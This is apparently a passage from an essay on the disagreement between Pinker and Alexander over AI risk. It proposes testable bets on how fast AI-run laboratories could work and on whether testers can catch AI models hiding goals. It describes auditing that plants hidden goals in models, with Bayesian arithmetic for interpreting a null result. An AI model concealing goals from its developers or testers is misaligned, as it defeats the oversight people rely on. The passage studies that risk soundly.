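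Pinker's suggestion of betting on verifiable predictions could have brought him and Alexander most of the way to resolving their disagreement. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so they would have to bet on questions that their disagreement depends on. Their writings suggest two such questions.

The first is about experiments. *By the end of 2030, will AI systems in charge of a chemistry or biology laboratory finish a research programme at least five times as fast as human experts with the same equipment and budget?* Pinker's view of knowledge implies that they won't, because experiments take time. If the AI systems are that fast, his first argument is much weaker. If they aren't, Alexander should consider a rapid leap in technology less likely. In June he thought there was a 25% chance that, within two years of AGI, an AI would be able to produce a century's progress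 in one year. Slower progress would also give people longer to find and fix dangerous systems, so he should say how far his 20% estimate would fall.

The second crux, hidden goals, applies to both Alexander's cake-baking AI and the question on Pinker's podcast of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. *By the end of 2030, will outside testers catch a leading AI model concealing a goal that its developer had looked for and believed was absent?* If they do, Pinker should be more worried. If they don't, the result is hard to interpret, because testers would also miss an AI that hides its goals well.

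Pinker and Alexander could deal with this by measuring how good the testers are. Researchers would train some models to hide a goal, mix them with ordinary ones, and see how many the testers find. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular model has a hidden goal, and the testers, who never raise false alarms, find nothing. Her estimate should fall to about 5% if the testers catch 80% of the planted goals, but only to about 17% if they catch 20%. Both men could agree on that arithmetic now, and each could write down how he would estimate the risk of extinction after either result.
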